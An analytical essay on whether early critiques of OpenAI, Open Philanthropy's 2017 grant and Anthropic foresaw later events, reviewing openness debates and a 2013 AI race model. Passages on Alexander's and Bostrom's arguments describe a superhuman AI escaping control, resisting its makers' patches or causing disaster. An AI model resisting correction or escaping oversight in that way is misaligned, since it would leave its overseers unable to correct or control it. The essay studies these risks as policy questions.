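# Early objections to the AI safety community's strategic bets: were the failures foreseeable?

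## The bets, the critics and what "foreseeable" means

The field of AI safety tries to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence, above all from systems that might one day match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Its researchers and the donors who fund them form a fairly small community in which many of the leading figures know one another. Between 2015 and 2021, several of those figures made strategic bets, which were large commitments made under uncertainty to influence how AI develops. Three of these bets were on safety-minded laboratories, organisations that build advanced AI themselves and give safety as a main reason for existing. Some members of the community helped to launch OpenAI, others funded it, and others backed Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff set up as a rival.

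Others objected at the time, including some in the same community. Readers now cite their objections as proof that anyone could have foreseen the trouble. Whether the objections prove that depends largely on what "foreseen" means.

### Three bets

On 11 December 2015, a group of researchers and technology investors announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its donors, including Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI (2015) expected to spend only a tiny part of that in the next few years. The founders reasoned that human-level AI might do enormous good or enormous damage, that nobody could tell when it would arrive, and that by then there should be a leading institute able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". As a nonprofit, OpenAI would be free from shareholders. It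 would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Higginbotham (2015) reported in Fortune on the day of the announcement, in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, that OpenAI would make its advances public.

The founders had thought about the dangers of openness, at least a little. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The launch text also seems to have included a qualification that is now missing. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), written that day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, quotes the text as saying that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". OpenAI's page now has only "as possible". The difference matters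 for judging the plan's critics, because the wording they could read in 2015 was more cautious than today's.

This first bet was only loosely the safety community's own. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists Musk as a key funder of the field in those years and Thiel as an earlier one. But much of the founding team came from mainstream machine learning, and some people close to the field disliked the plan from the start.

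The second bet was much more clearly the community's. In March 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation with AI risk among its focus areas, recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had responded with the larger proposal. Around that time, OpenAI reported having 60 full-time researchers and engineers. In the same year, by Timelines Wiki's count, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a much older group that worked only on the risks.

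Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to gain influence at OpenAI. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership, and that Karnofsky would press for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend) and for analysis of future policy problems. It reasoned, roughly, that if AI powerful enough to transform society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would fairly likely be among the most important organisations, with far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. It therefore considered a board seat valuable even if the seat had only a modest chance of making a difference. The foundation also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two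 OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who advised it on technical matters, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Four years later both Amodeis had left OpenAI, where Dario had been vice-president of research and Daniela vice-president of safety and policy. Their new company, Anthropic, was the third bet. At least nine colleagues joined them there, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, on 28 May. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also took part. The company promised large AI systems that people could steer and interpret, and expected to focus on research at first.

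One commenter under *What just happened*, a later retrospective on the field, made the case for a second laboratory in a form that many of its supporters would probably accept. The commenter argued that some company was going to be at the frontier anyway, and that having Anthropic there gave the world more good alignment research than the likely alternative would have, as well as a leading developer that worries about AI takeover and might support a pause.

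### What happened, and why "came true" needs care

Critics of the first two bets start with what OpenAI became. In 2019 it created a subsidiary in which investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. DT Next's *OPENAI case* discusses this alongside the laboratory's retreat from openness. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages that year, and in 2020 it offered the successor, GPT-3, only as a paid service. It released ChatGPT in late 2022, which Timelines Wiki calls a likely trigger of the "arms race" that followed among AI companies, including Anthropic. A year later OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days.

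Another commenter under *What just happened* concluded from this history that the community had set out to make alignment advance faster than capabilities research (the work that makes AI systems more powerful) but had done the reverse. A reply argued that capabilities were easier to advance, and that any attempt to draw attention to powerful AI was bound to inspire some people to race towards it. If so, it is unclear that anybody made a mistake.

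No court has settled the matter either. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, sued its leaders, alleging that they had betrayed its founding vision. In May 2026 a jury found unanimously that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission. So it remains in dispute whether the three bets failed. An objection "came true" if a particular prediction in it matched later events, which can happen even if the bet was not a mistake.

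### Two readings of the early objections

On one reading the objections are damning, because the critics had no inside information. They worked from OpenAI's public statements and ordinary reasoning about incentives. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, for example, appeared in the organization's first years. If a blogger could work this out in spare hours, a foundation with paid staff, technical advisers and weekly access to the laboratory could have done so too.

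The rival reading is that any large and ambitious venture attracts so many objections that some are bound to resemble what happens next. Critics say it will be too open, too secretive, too hasty or unproductive, and people later quote the objections that matched events. Someone who wrote in 2015 that OpenAI would spend all its money and produce nothing of interest has no reason to bring it up now, and nobody else has much reason to look for it. On this account, a surviving warning is weak evidence until one knows something about the full set of objections, meaning everything critics said against the bet in the period, including what proved wrong and what everyone has forgotten.

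Two biases that psychologists have studied make the first reading more tempting than it should be. Hindsight bias is judging an outcome, after learning it, to have been more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is judging the quality of a decision by its result, even though the result doesn't change what the decider knew at the time. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose two people read Open Philanthropy's grant page today. The first thinks OpenAI's commercial turn was obvious from it in 2017, which is hindsight bias if it wasn't. The second accepts that nobody could have known but still calls the grant careless because of how things went, which is outcome bias.

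Neither of these shows that the critics were wrong. People can exaggerate how obvious an outcome was even when it was fairly obvious. The two readings can also both be partly right, since people may remember a good warning for reasons unrelated to its quality.

### Four claims inside "it was foreseeable"

People who call a failure foreseeable may be making any of at least four claims, and evidence for the easiest one tends to be used as if it supported the rest.

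The easiest standard to meet for calling a failure foreseeable is that someone foresaw it, and one dated document is enough to show that. The document may be evidence of its author's judgement, but it is little evidence of what anyone else should have believed, because with enough authors someone will foresee nearly anything.

A stronger claim is that the outcome was probable given the evidence at the time. Supporting it takes reasons that would have persuaded someone who did not know what happened later. In March 2017, OpenAI was a small nonprofit with rich donors, and it did not create its for-profit arm until 2019. To show that this change was likely, a critic would have had to argue from evidence available in 2017, such as the price of computing power or what usually happens to nonprofits whose ambitions outgrow their donations.

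Another claim is that a careful decision-maker should have acted on the warning. This doesn't follow from the previous claim, and it can be true even if that claim is false. For example, suppose a grant costs 5 units and has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.1 × 100 − 5 = +5, so it is worth making despite a 90% chance of failure. Now suppose a critic points out a further 10% chance of doing 80 units of harm. The expected value falls to 10 − 8 − 5 = −3, so the grant is no longer worth making, even though the harm is unlikely. Open Philanthropy said explicitly that it would "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact", so a critic who said the grant would probably achieve little was telling it nothing new, while one who identified a harm it had omitted or underestimated was giving it something to act on.

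It is therefore most useful to call a failure foreseeable if, on the evidence available at the time, it was likely enough that a careful decision-maker should have given it weight. That need not have meant refusing. Open Philanthropy, for example, could have taken a warning seriously by asking for firmer conditions and still have made the grant.

The last claim, that a better option was available, is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A commenter on the forum post *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had reviewed the foundation's correspondence and talked to Karnofsky, put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at effectively 0%. The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have needed new money sooner and created its for-profit arm earlier. A reply asked whether, without the $30 million,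 OpenAI would have achieved enough to persuade Microsoft to invest before the cash ran out. The obvious alternatives also have problems. One commenter on *What just happened* argued that more money for MIRI in 2016 would have paid for a plan to build a self-improving AI with a tiny team, though others doubted that MIRI still held that plan by then. A fair comparison between the grant and an untried alternative has to allow for the ways the alternative could also have gone wrong.

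Much of the dispute over the early objections seems to be one side proving the first claim while the other denies the fourth, and both can be right.

### Six questions for an objection

We can mostly tell which of these claims an objection supports by asking six questions about it, beyond whether it sounds wise today.

1. When did the critic write it down? It has to predate the result, and it also matters which decision it predates. A warning from the last weeks of 2015 came too late for OpenAI's founders and in plenty of time for the 2017 grant. A memory, years afterwards, of having been worried all along is much weaker evidence than either.

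2. How specific was it? "This could go badly" fits almost any future. "OpenAI will take outside investors within five years" could have turned out false, so its author deserves credit for its turning out true.

3. What mechanism did it name? Mechanism match means that the harm came about in the way the critic said it would, and not only that something bad happened. If a critic feared that OpenAI would hand dangerous research to everyone, the later complaint that OpenAI keeps its research to itself does not vindicate that fear, even though both are complaints about OpenAI.

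4. How confident was the critic? A person who gave disaster a one-in-five chance and a person who was sure of it look equally prescient in a quotation ten years on. They were giving the decision-makers quite different advice.

5. What did the critic propose instead? Many objections stop at the objection. That is no fault in a critic, but it leaves the fourth claim without support, and a funder with money to spend has to compare the grant with something.

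6. Did the objection reach the people who were deciding? If it didn't, they cannot have ignored it, though they may still be to blame for not looking. For the 2017 grant there is unusually good evidence on this point. Open Philanthropy listed three sources at the foot of its grant page. Two were OpenAI's own web pages, and the third was "Should AI Be Open?", a critical essay from the blog Slate Star Codex.

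## Published objections to OpenAI's openness, 2015 to 2016

Much of the early argument about OpenAI concerned its plan to give its work away. The launch announcement was fairly mild on this point. OpenAI wrote that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Altman and Musk went much further in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, published within days of the launch. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence, Altman expected that it would, but said it would be open source and that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". Other people could build on the work without having to share what they made.

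Musk and Altman wanted to stop any one company or person from controlling a superhuman AI. Musk thought that many AIs would probably be better than a few, and that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. When Levy asked what would happen if "Dr. Evil" used OpenAI's work, Musk replied that the founders had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good, so their many AIs would together contain the few bad ones, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest. The critics doubted his assumption that AIs in many hands would keep one another in check.

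### Alexander's case against openness

The best-known reply is *Should AI Be Open?*, which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander posted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 17 December 2015, six days after the launch. He quoted the interview at length. His quotation from the launch text lacks the word "safely", so either OpenAI had already changed the sentence or Alexander shortened it and made the plan look a little more reckless than it was.

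Alexander thought Levy's question about Dr. Evil was the wrong one because it assumed that somebody could control a superhuman AI. He imagined two other developers, drawing on *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. Building without testing is quicker, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, with the best researchers seeing what was at stake and going to work for Dr. Good.

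Open publication removes that advantage. Alexander gave no figures, but suppose Dr. Good's team is three years ahead and needs two years of testing once it has worked out how to build the AI. If it keeps its designs private, it finishes with a year to spare. If it publishes them, Dr. Amoral can skip the research and the testing, and switches the AI on first. The pace of the whole field then depends on "the most careless person in the world".

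This would matter much less if people could notice and correct mistakes as they went along, so the argument also depends on a hard takeoff, a very rapid jump from modest to far-beyond-human AI. Alexander's example was an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, by 1 February. He argued mainly by analogy with evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands of years to get from there to people with nuclear weapons. He suspected that once researchers had the basic principles, going from cow-level to human-level intelligence might take little more than adding more simulated neurons. If so, there would be almost no period in which ordinary people owned useful AIs that could restrain one another, and Altman's defence would fail.

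The argument also depends on such an AI being hard to control. Computers do what people tell them to do, which often isn't what those people meant. Google Maps, after years of use by tens of millions of people, still occasionally suggested driving off a cliff. Google could patch that quietly, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist the patch. If the jump from cow-level to superhuman AI is quick, tests on the cow-level system may reveal little about its successor, which would have many more ways to cause trouble.

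Alexander presented the choice as a trade-off. Openness risks human extinction if takeoff is fast and control is difficult, but if progress is slow and control is easy, it stops anyone from using sole possession of an AI to gain too much power. He thought concentrated power was much the smaller danger. Microsoft had once seemed likely to dominate computing, but competitors overtook it, and governments tend to break up or regulate companies that become too strong. He argued that an AI's owner could escape government control only if AI improved too quickly for anyone to react, which would be a hard takeoff, when publishing the designs is dangerous anyway.

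Alexander's argument is neat, but it has a gap. He wrote a good deal about fast takeoff with difficult control and some about slow progress with easy control, but almost nothing about slow progress with control still unsolved. In that case, careless developers could do damage with published designs, though outsiders would also have years to study those designs and find their faults. We can't determine from his argument which effect would be larger.

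The essay ends much less confidently than it begins. Musk, Altman and Thiel were well informed about AI risk, and Alexander's biggest hope was that "as usual they are smarter than I am and know something I don't". Failing that, he hoped they had made a simple error and would correct it. He feared that OpenAI was an act of desperation by careful people who were losing a race. He hoped they would not skimp on safety research and would have "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". A reader in 2015 who found Alexander entirely convincing could therefore still have supported OpenAI if it dropped the promise in the Levy interview.

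### Open about what?

Bostrom took up the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which was circulating by August 2016 and appeared in *Global Policy* in 2017. The published version cites web pages he consulted as late as January 2017, so some of its wording may be later than the 2016 draft. Bostrom pointed out that a laboratory can be open about some things and closed about others. It might share its source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, the capabilities of its systems, or its goals and plans, and each of these has different effects.

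He also noted how open the field already was. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. OpenAI's promise therefore probably added less to what a careless developer could learn than Alexander's essay suggests.

In the near term, Bostrom expected more openness to do good on balance, mainly by spreading useful technology. He worried about the last stages before superhuman AI. Suppose safety measures take six months to build and test after the AI itself works. A developer with a year's lead could do this work and still be first, but a month's lead would be too short. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the AI a hundred times slower. When everyone has the same algorithms, leads shrink, and a large enough group of closely matched developers will probably include one willing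 to skip the safety work. Alexander's argument relied on a hard takeoff, whereas Bostrom's mainly requires a close race near the end.

Bostrom doubted Altman's defence as well. He argued that many AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw, and that competition among them wouldn't make them act in human interests. He observed that competition among modern humans did little to help the other human-like species that once shared the planet.

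Openness also would not reliably keep a small group from taking control. In a footnote, Bostrom gave a simple model in which building an advanced AI takes *k* key ideas and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. Someone working alone for *y* years has a probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) of finding a particular idea and *p^k* of finding all of them. For a group of *n* researchers, the probabilities are *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*) and *q^k*, so the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

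If *ry* = 0.1 and building the AI takes one idea, a group of ten is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed as one person. If it takes three ideas, the group is about 290 times as likely. Secrecy strongly favours large teams because every team has to find all the ideas for itself. If everyone publishes and only the last idea is missing, a small team has much better odds, which is roughly what Altman and Musk were trying to prevent. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic. He also thought that openness would favour those who already have wealth and power if the bottleneck turned out to be computing power rather than ideas.

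He also saw benefits in openness. Outside experts might notice dangers that a laboratory's own staff had persuaded themselves to ignore. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal much else, and he generally welcomed openness about goals and governance. In his view, openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it would help society prepare but might also intensify the race.

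His argument about timing is the most relevant to OpenAI. If advanced AI was still far off, he wrote, anything a laboratory published now would probably have spread by the time it mattered. A project could therefore begin open and close later, getting most of the benefits of openness while avoiding the worst harms. But a laboratory that can stop being open has not credibly committed to sharing the fruits of advanced AI, and the hope of such sharing was one of the main reasons for openness.

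Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, answered Alexander in March 2016 with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). The paper defended openness on behalf of a petition for transparency about how AI works and what people use it for. Hibbard thought a fast takeoff was unlikely because the first human-level AI would need computing power that only a few institutions have, and would probably already be using it fairly efficiently, leaving little room for a sudden jump. It would also need time to learn by interacting with the world. He conceded that Dr. Amoral might well download the published code, but argued that any project big enough to be dangerous would be hard to hide, and that governments could stop it if the public demanded it.

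Hibbard most feared social manipulation, in which AI slips persuasion into friendly conversation on behalf of paying clients and nobody outside the company can check. Altman expected openness to produce many equal AIs, but Hibbard expected a few large ones, because more intelligence earns more money, which buys more intelligence. He therefore supported Altman's policy but rejected Altman's main reason for it. He also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. Alexander doesn't answer this question in his essay, and it is a serious problem for his position, because outsiders have to trust that a closed laboratory is careful.

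In August 2016 the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna reviewed the dispute in *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016). She reported disagreement within the safety community as well as outside it, and considered both complete secrecy and complete openness really bad. She wanted a separate decision for each kind of information. She argued that papers and data were fairly safe to share, because it is hard to reconstruct the code from them, but that releasing all the code for a human-level AI would be extremely unsafe. She considered releasing no code impractical, since researchers want recognition and want others to be able to check their results. One compromise was to publish the part of the code that defines a system's goal, but not the part that makes the system good at achieving it. She also suggested that the leading companies agree on joint guidelines.

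By the summer of 2016, readers could therefore find a case against OpenAI's openness, a case for more of it, and two careful attempts to sort out which parts of OpenAI should be open, so the published objections did not amount to a single warning.

### OpenAI's retreat, and its partial return

OpenAI became less open within a few years. In its 2018 charter, it predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The first prominent case was GPT-2, which could write fairly convincing paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) described the model, but OpenAI withheld its dataset, training code and weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonations and spam, so it published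 a technical paper and a much smaller version instead.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported a day after the decision that academic language researchers had reacted largely negatively, with some claiming that the model was nothing special. OpenAI had conceded that others could reproduce it. Several researchers did so in 2019, in whole or in part, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

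OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. In August it said malicious use might still change its plans for the largest one, but Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported its release on 5 November. By then OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although a partner institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Readers rated the largest version's text only slightly more credible than the next largest's, 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10, which made OpenAI more willing to release it.

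OpenAI became much more closed with GPT-4, in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, and OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name* (Mollman, 2023) covers the mockery that followed and an interview in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, said of the old policy, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it made no sense to open-source AI if it was going to become unbelievably potent, which resembled Alexander's objection. But he also said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

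OpenAI later moved partly back toward openness. At the end of January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention with its open-weight model R1, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that a new policy wasn't the highest priority (Fortune, 2025). On 5 August, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced two language models whose weights anyone could download, the first OpenAI had released since GPT-2. The larger one came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models, on reasoning tests, and ran on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

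Before the release, OpenAI trained the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and concluded that even then it did not reach the "high" level of dangerous capability in the company's own safety framework. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, noted that OpenAI still kept its most valuable intellectual property private. Other developers have continued to release capable open-weight models up to autumn 2026.

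### Predictions against events

| Claim from 2015 or 2016 | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander: with open designs, a careless developer could build superhuman AI first | OpenAI stopped publishing full details of its leading models | Untested |
| Bostrom: a project could begin open and close later | OpenAI did this between 2019 and 2023 | Good |
| Bostrom: reversible openness is no credible commitment | OpenAI reversed it, and in 2023 Musk complained that the company had become "closed source" | Good |
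| Hibbard: the first human-level AI will need computing power that few institutions have | The larger gpt-oss model runs on one processor, but training a model takes far more than running it | Unclear |
| Krakovna: it is hard to rebuild a system from papers and data | Researchers reproduced GPT-2 within the year, though they also had OpenAI's smaller version to work from | Poor for GPT-2 |

The two good matches are both Bostrom's. He described what a laboratory could do and what would follow if it did, but he did not claim that OpenAI would do it, so neither was really a forecast.

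Alexander was less accurate about the mechanism of harm than his reputation suggests. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because malicious people might use it, which is the Dr. Evil problem he had told readers to forget about. He feared a system that nobody could control, and GPT-2, which sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water, was not one. OpenAI did adopt a process for deciding what not to share too quickly, as he had hoped, but it did so because of a different danger.

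All four writers discussed code, designs or papers, but none singled out model weights, which later became the main subject of the debate. With GPT-2, OpenAI published the science and withheld the weights, a combination that the 2016 advice covers only loosely.

Open-weight models from DeepSeek and others come closest to testing the fear that openness is dangerous. They have put capable systems within reach of careful and careless people alike, and no catastrophe of the kind Alexander described has followed. This counts somewhat against the view that openness is dangerous at every stage. It is barely evidence against Alexander, who thought the danger would begin when AI shot past human level, or Bostrom, who expected early openness to do little harm. But if no outcome so far could have counted against their warnings, the lack of contrary evidence does not strongly support them.

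### When people heed a warning

Even a clearer prediction would have been hard to assess, because OpenAI moved towards the critics' position before anyone could see the effects of its original policy.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a critic believed that OpenAI had a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe by now if it published everything, a defender put that chance at 1%, and both put it at 1% if OpenAI kept its strongest work private. If OpenAI had published everything and no catastrophe had followed, the critic would have given that outcome a 70% chance and the defender 99%. An observer who initially found them equally credible should then have favoured the defender by 99 to 70, or about 59% to 41%. But OpenAI began keeping its strongest work private, and both had given a 99% chance of no catastrophe in that case, so the observer should still be at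 50%. The absence of a catastrophe therefore doesn't refute the critic, nor does OpenAI's change of mind show that publishing everything would have caused one.

Sutskever's admission still has some value as evidence, because he knew the technology from the inside and came to find the argument against openness convincing. But he also worked for a company that profited from secrecy, which makes that evidence weaker.

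It is harder to say whether OpenAI heeded the critics or adopted the position they wanted for its own reasons. The critics' arguments could certainly have influenced it. OpenAI's leaders discussed Alexander's essay by email in January 2016. Bostrom thanked Miles Brundage and Allan Dafoe for their help with his paper, and three years later Brundage co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and Dafoe commented on a draft of it. OpenAI cited safety in both its charter and its GPT-2 decision, but by the time of GPT-4, according to Sutskever, competition was the stronger motive. The partial return to openness in 2025 also fits a commercial explanation fairly well. A laboratory that cared only about the dangers of open release seems unlikely to resume it when its models had become far more capable, although OpenAI did test for misuse first and kept its best models closed.

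The motive matters because Alexander and Bostrom wanted careful developers to have a lead that would give them time to work on safety. A laboratory that hides its methods because, in Sutskever's words, "there are many, many companies who want to do the same thing" may have no such lead. Bostrom had feared that openness would produce close competition, but it developed even as OpenAI was becoming more secretive.

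Critics in 2016 had also warned against both open and closed development. Because OpenAI became closed, Hibbard's question about how anyone can check on Dr. Good now seems far-sighted, and Alexander's essay does not.

The objection to openness was still reasonable. It gave a mechanism by which openness could do harm, and it came early enough to influence OpenAI's later funders. Acting on it would also have required little sacrifice, since by Bostrom's reasoning OpenAI could wait some years before giving up openness without losing much. A careful funder should have given the objection weight in 2017, for instance by asking OpenAI how it decided what to publish.

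One passage in Alexander's essay helps OpenAI's defenders. After talking to some people in the field, he had the impression of "a competition that was heating up", in which careless teams were moving faster than anyone had expected. He wrote this six days after OpenAI's launch, when it had hardly begun work, and he described the new laboratory as a response to a race already under way. He was reporting second-hand and named no teams, so the passage is weak evidence, but he was a critic with no obvious reason to make excuses for OpenAI. The passage counts against citing him to show that OpenAI started the race, though it leaves open whether OpenAI went on to make the race faster.

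## Published warnings that safety-minded laboratories would speed up a race

Some critics thought OpenAI would do harm even if it published nothing, because they expected it to create race dynamics, a rivalry that leads AI developers to move faster and spend less effort on safety than each would alone. Before OpenAI existed, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had described such a race in a small mathematical model, written for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University.

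### The 2013 race model

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

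Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity towards one another. Teams don't care who wins if *e* is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The researchers thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build AI. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than having an equally careful rival win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now *ε* more likely to cause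 a disaster, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

With two teams, total enmity (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 1/2, and there is a 50% chance of disaster.

Surprisingly, the risk is higher if the teams know more. A team that knows its own capability *x*, but nobody else's, chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which is *x*/2 in the same example. The more capable team wins. Its capability is the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1, which averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 67%.

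If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the gap in capability between the top two teams. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by dropping some of its own precautions and overtaking. The gap between two random numbers also averages 1/3, so the risk is again 67%.

Putting other numbers into the formulas, with *µ* still at 1, gives these risks of disaster:

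| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In these examples, more enmity raises the risk, and so do more teams, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats a large field, so extra teams can make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues still thought the most helpful way to change the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. They also suggested building trust and agreeing on common aims.

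These results depend on strong assumptions. The first AI must be so powerful that coming second is worth little, and precautions must always slow development. Readers questioned the assumption about precautions during *AI arms race*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community debates. They argued that developers have some incentive to make a system safe because an unsafe one won't be effective in the real world. They also suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

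Teams in the model choose how careful to be, but nothing they do makes AI arrive sooner. The model therefore supports the claim that an extra laboratory makes its rivals less careful, but not the claim that the laboratory makes powerful AI arrive sooner. Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic have often made both claims.

In 2015, the model could have been used to argue for or against supporting OpenAI. A lone team takes every precaution because it has nobody to beat, so adding a hostile rival raises the risk from zero to 50%. But if enmity is only 0.5 and nobody knows how capable anyone is, two teams are as safe as one. A person who expected OpenAI and DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, to be fairly friendly rivals could accept the model and still support OpenAI. The model also assumes that a lone team will be careful and that its success will be good for the world. Musk and Altman doubted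 this, and that doubt was the founders' main reason for acting.

### Hoffman's two predictions

Ben Hoffman applied similar reasoning to a real laboratory in April 2017, a few weeks after Open Philanthropy announced its grant. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that a comfortable lead had allowed DeepMind to stop and check its work if it seemed about to do something really dangerous. Now that OpenAI was a credible close competitor, he argued, DeepMind was more dangerous than before, whatever one thought of it to begin with.

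In Hoffman's account, teams can end up racing without any of them being reckless. One team worries that another will release a dangerous superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, so it skips some safety steps to finish first. The other team sees it hurrying, trusts itself more than its rival, and hurries too. Like Alexander, Hoffman thought this was mainly a problem in a hard takeoff and worried that OpenAI's publications would help less careful competitors.

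Hoffman made this part of the essay conditional on OpenAI and DeepMind working on problems relevant to superintelligence. He thought it more likely that they largely weren't.

In that case Hoffman expected a different kind of harm. OpenAI would present ordinary AI research as a route to safe superintelligence, which would draw money and attention away from groups working directly on alignment, such as MIRI and FHI. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was already larger than its recent grants to MIRI, FHI and two similar organisations combined. Karnofsky would also spend a good part of his AI safety time on OpenAI. Hoffman suspected that alignment groups would find it harder to raise money in the long run, and perhaps to recruit, because people who became interested in AI safety would hear about OpenAI first. He also thought that if the research had little to do with superintelligence, publishing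 it would do a lot of good.

Hoffman's prediction of a race was fairly accurate, and so was part of his explanation for it. The evidence comes from *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a later post that quotes at length from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. In Hao's account, after GPT-2, Dario Amodei argued internally that OpenAI should build larger language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. The post interprets this as a plan to get ahead of reckless competitors and use the lead to make the models safe. If that's right, Amodei was hurrying because he trusted his own team more than its rivals, which is almost exactly what Hoffman had described.

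Other parts of the prediction fit events less well. Much of the later rush was commercial. Google's leaders, for example, declared a "code red" because ChatGPT threatened their business. There has also been no hard takeoff, the scenario in which Hoffman thought a rushed mistake could kill everyone.

Hoffman deserves credit for correctly saying what would follow if the two laboratories' work turned out to be relevant to superintelligence, but his essay did not confidently forecast a race. For example, if he gave a 40% chance that the work was relevant and an 80% chance of a damaging race if it was, he would have put the chance of a race by this route at 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. These numbers are invented, but they fit what he wrote.

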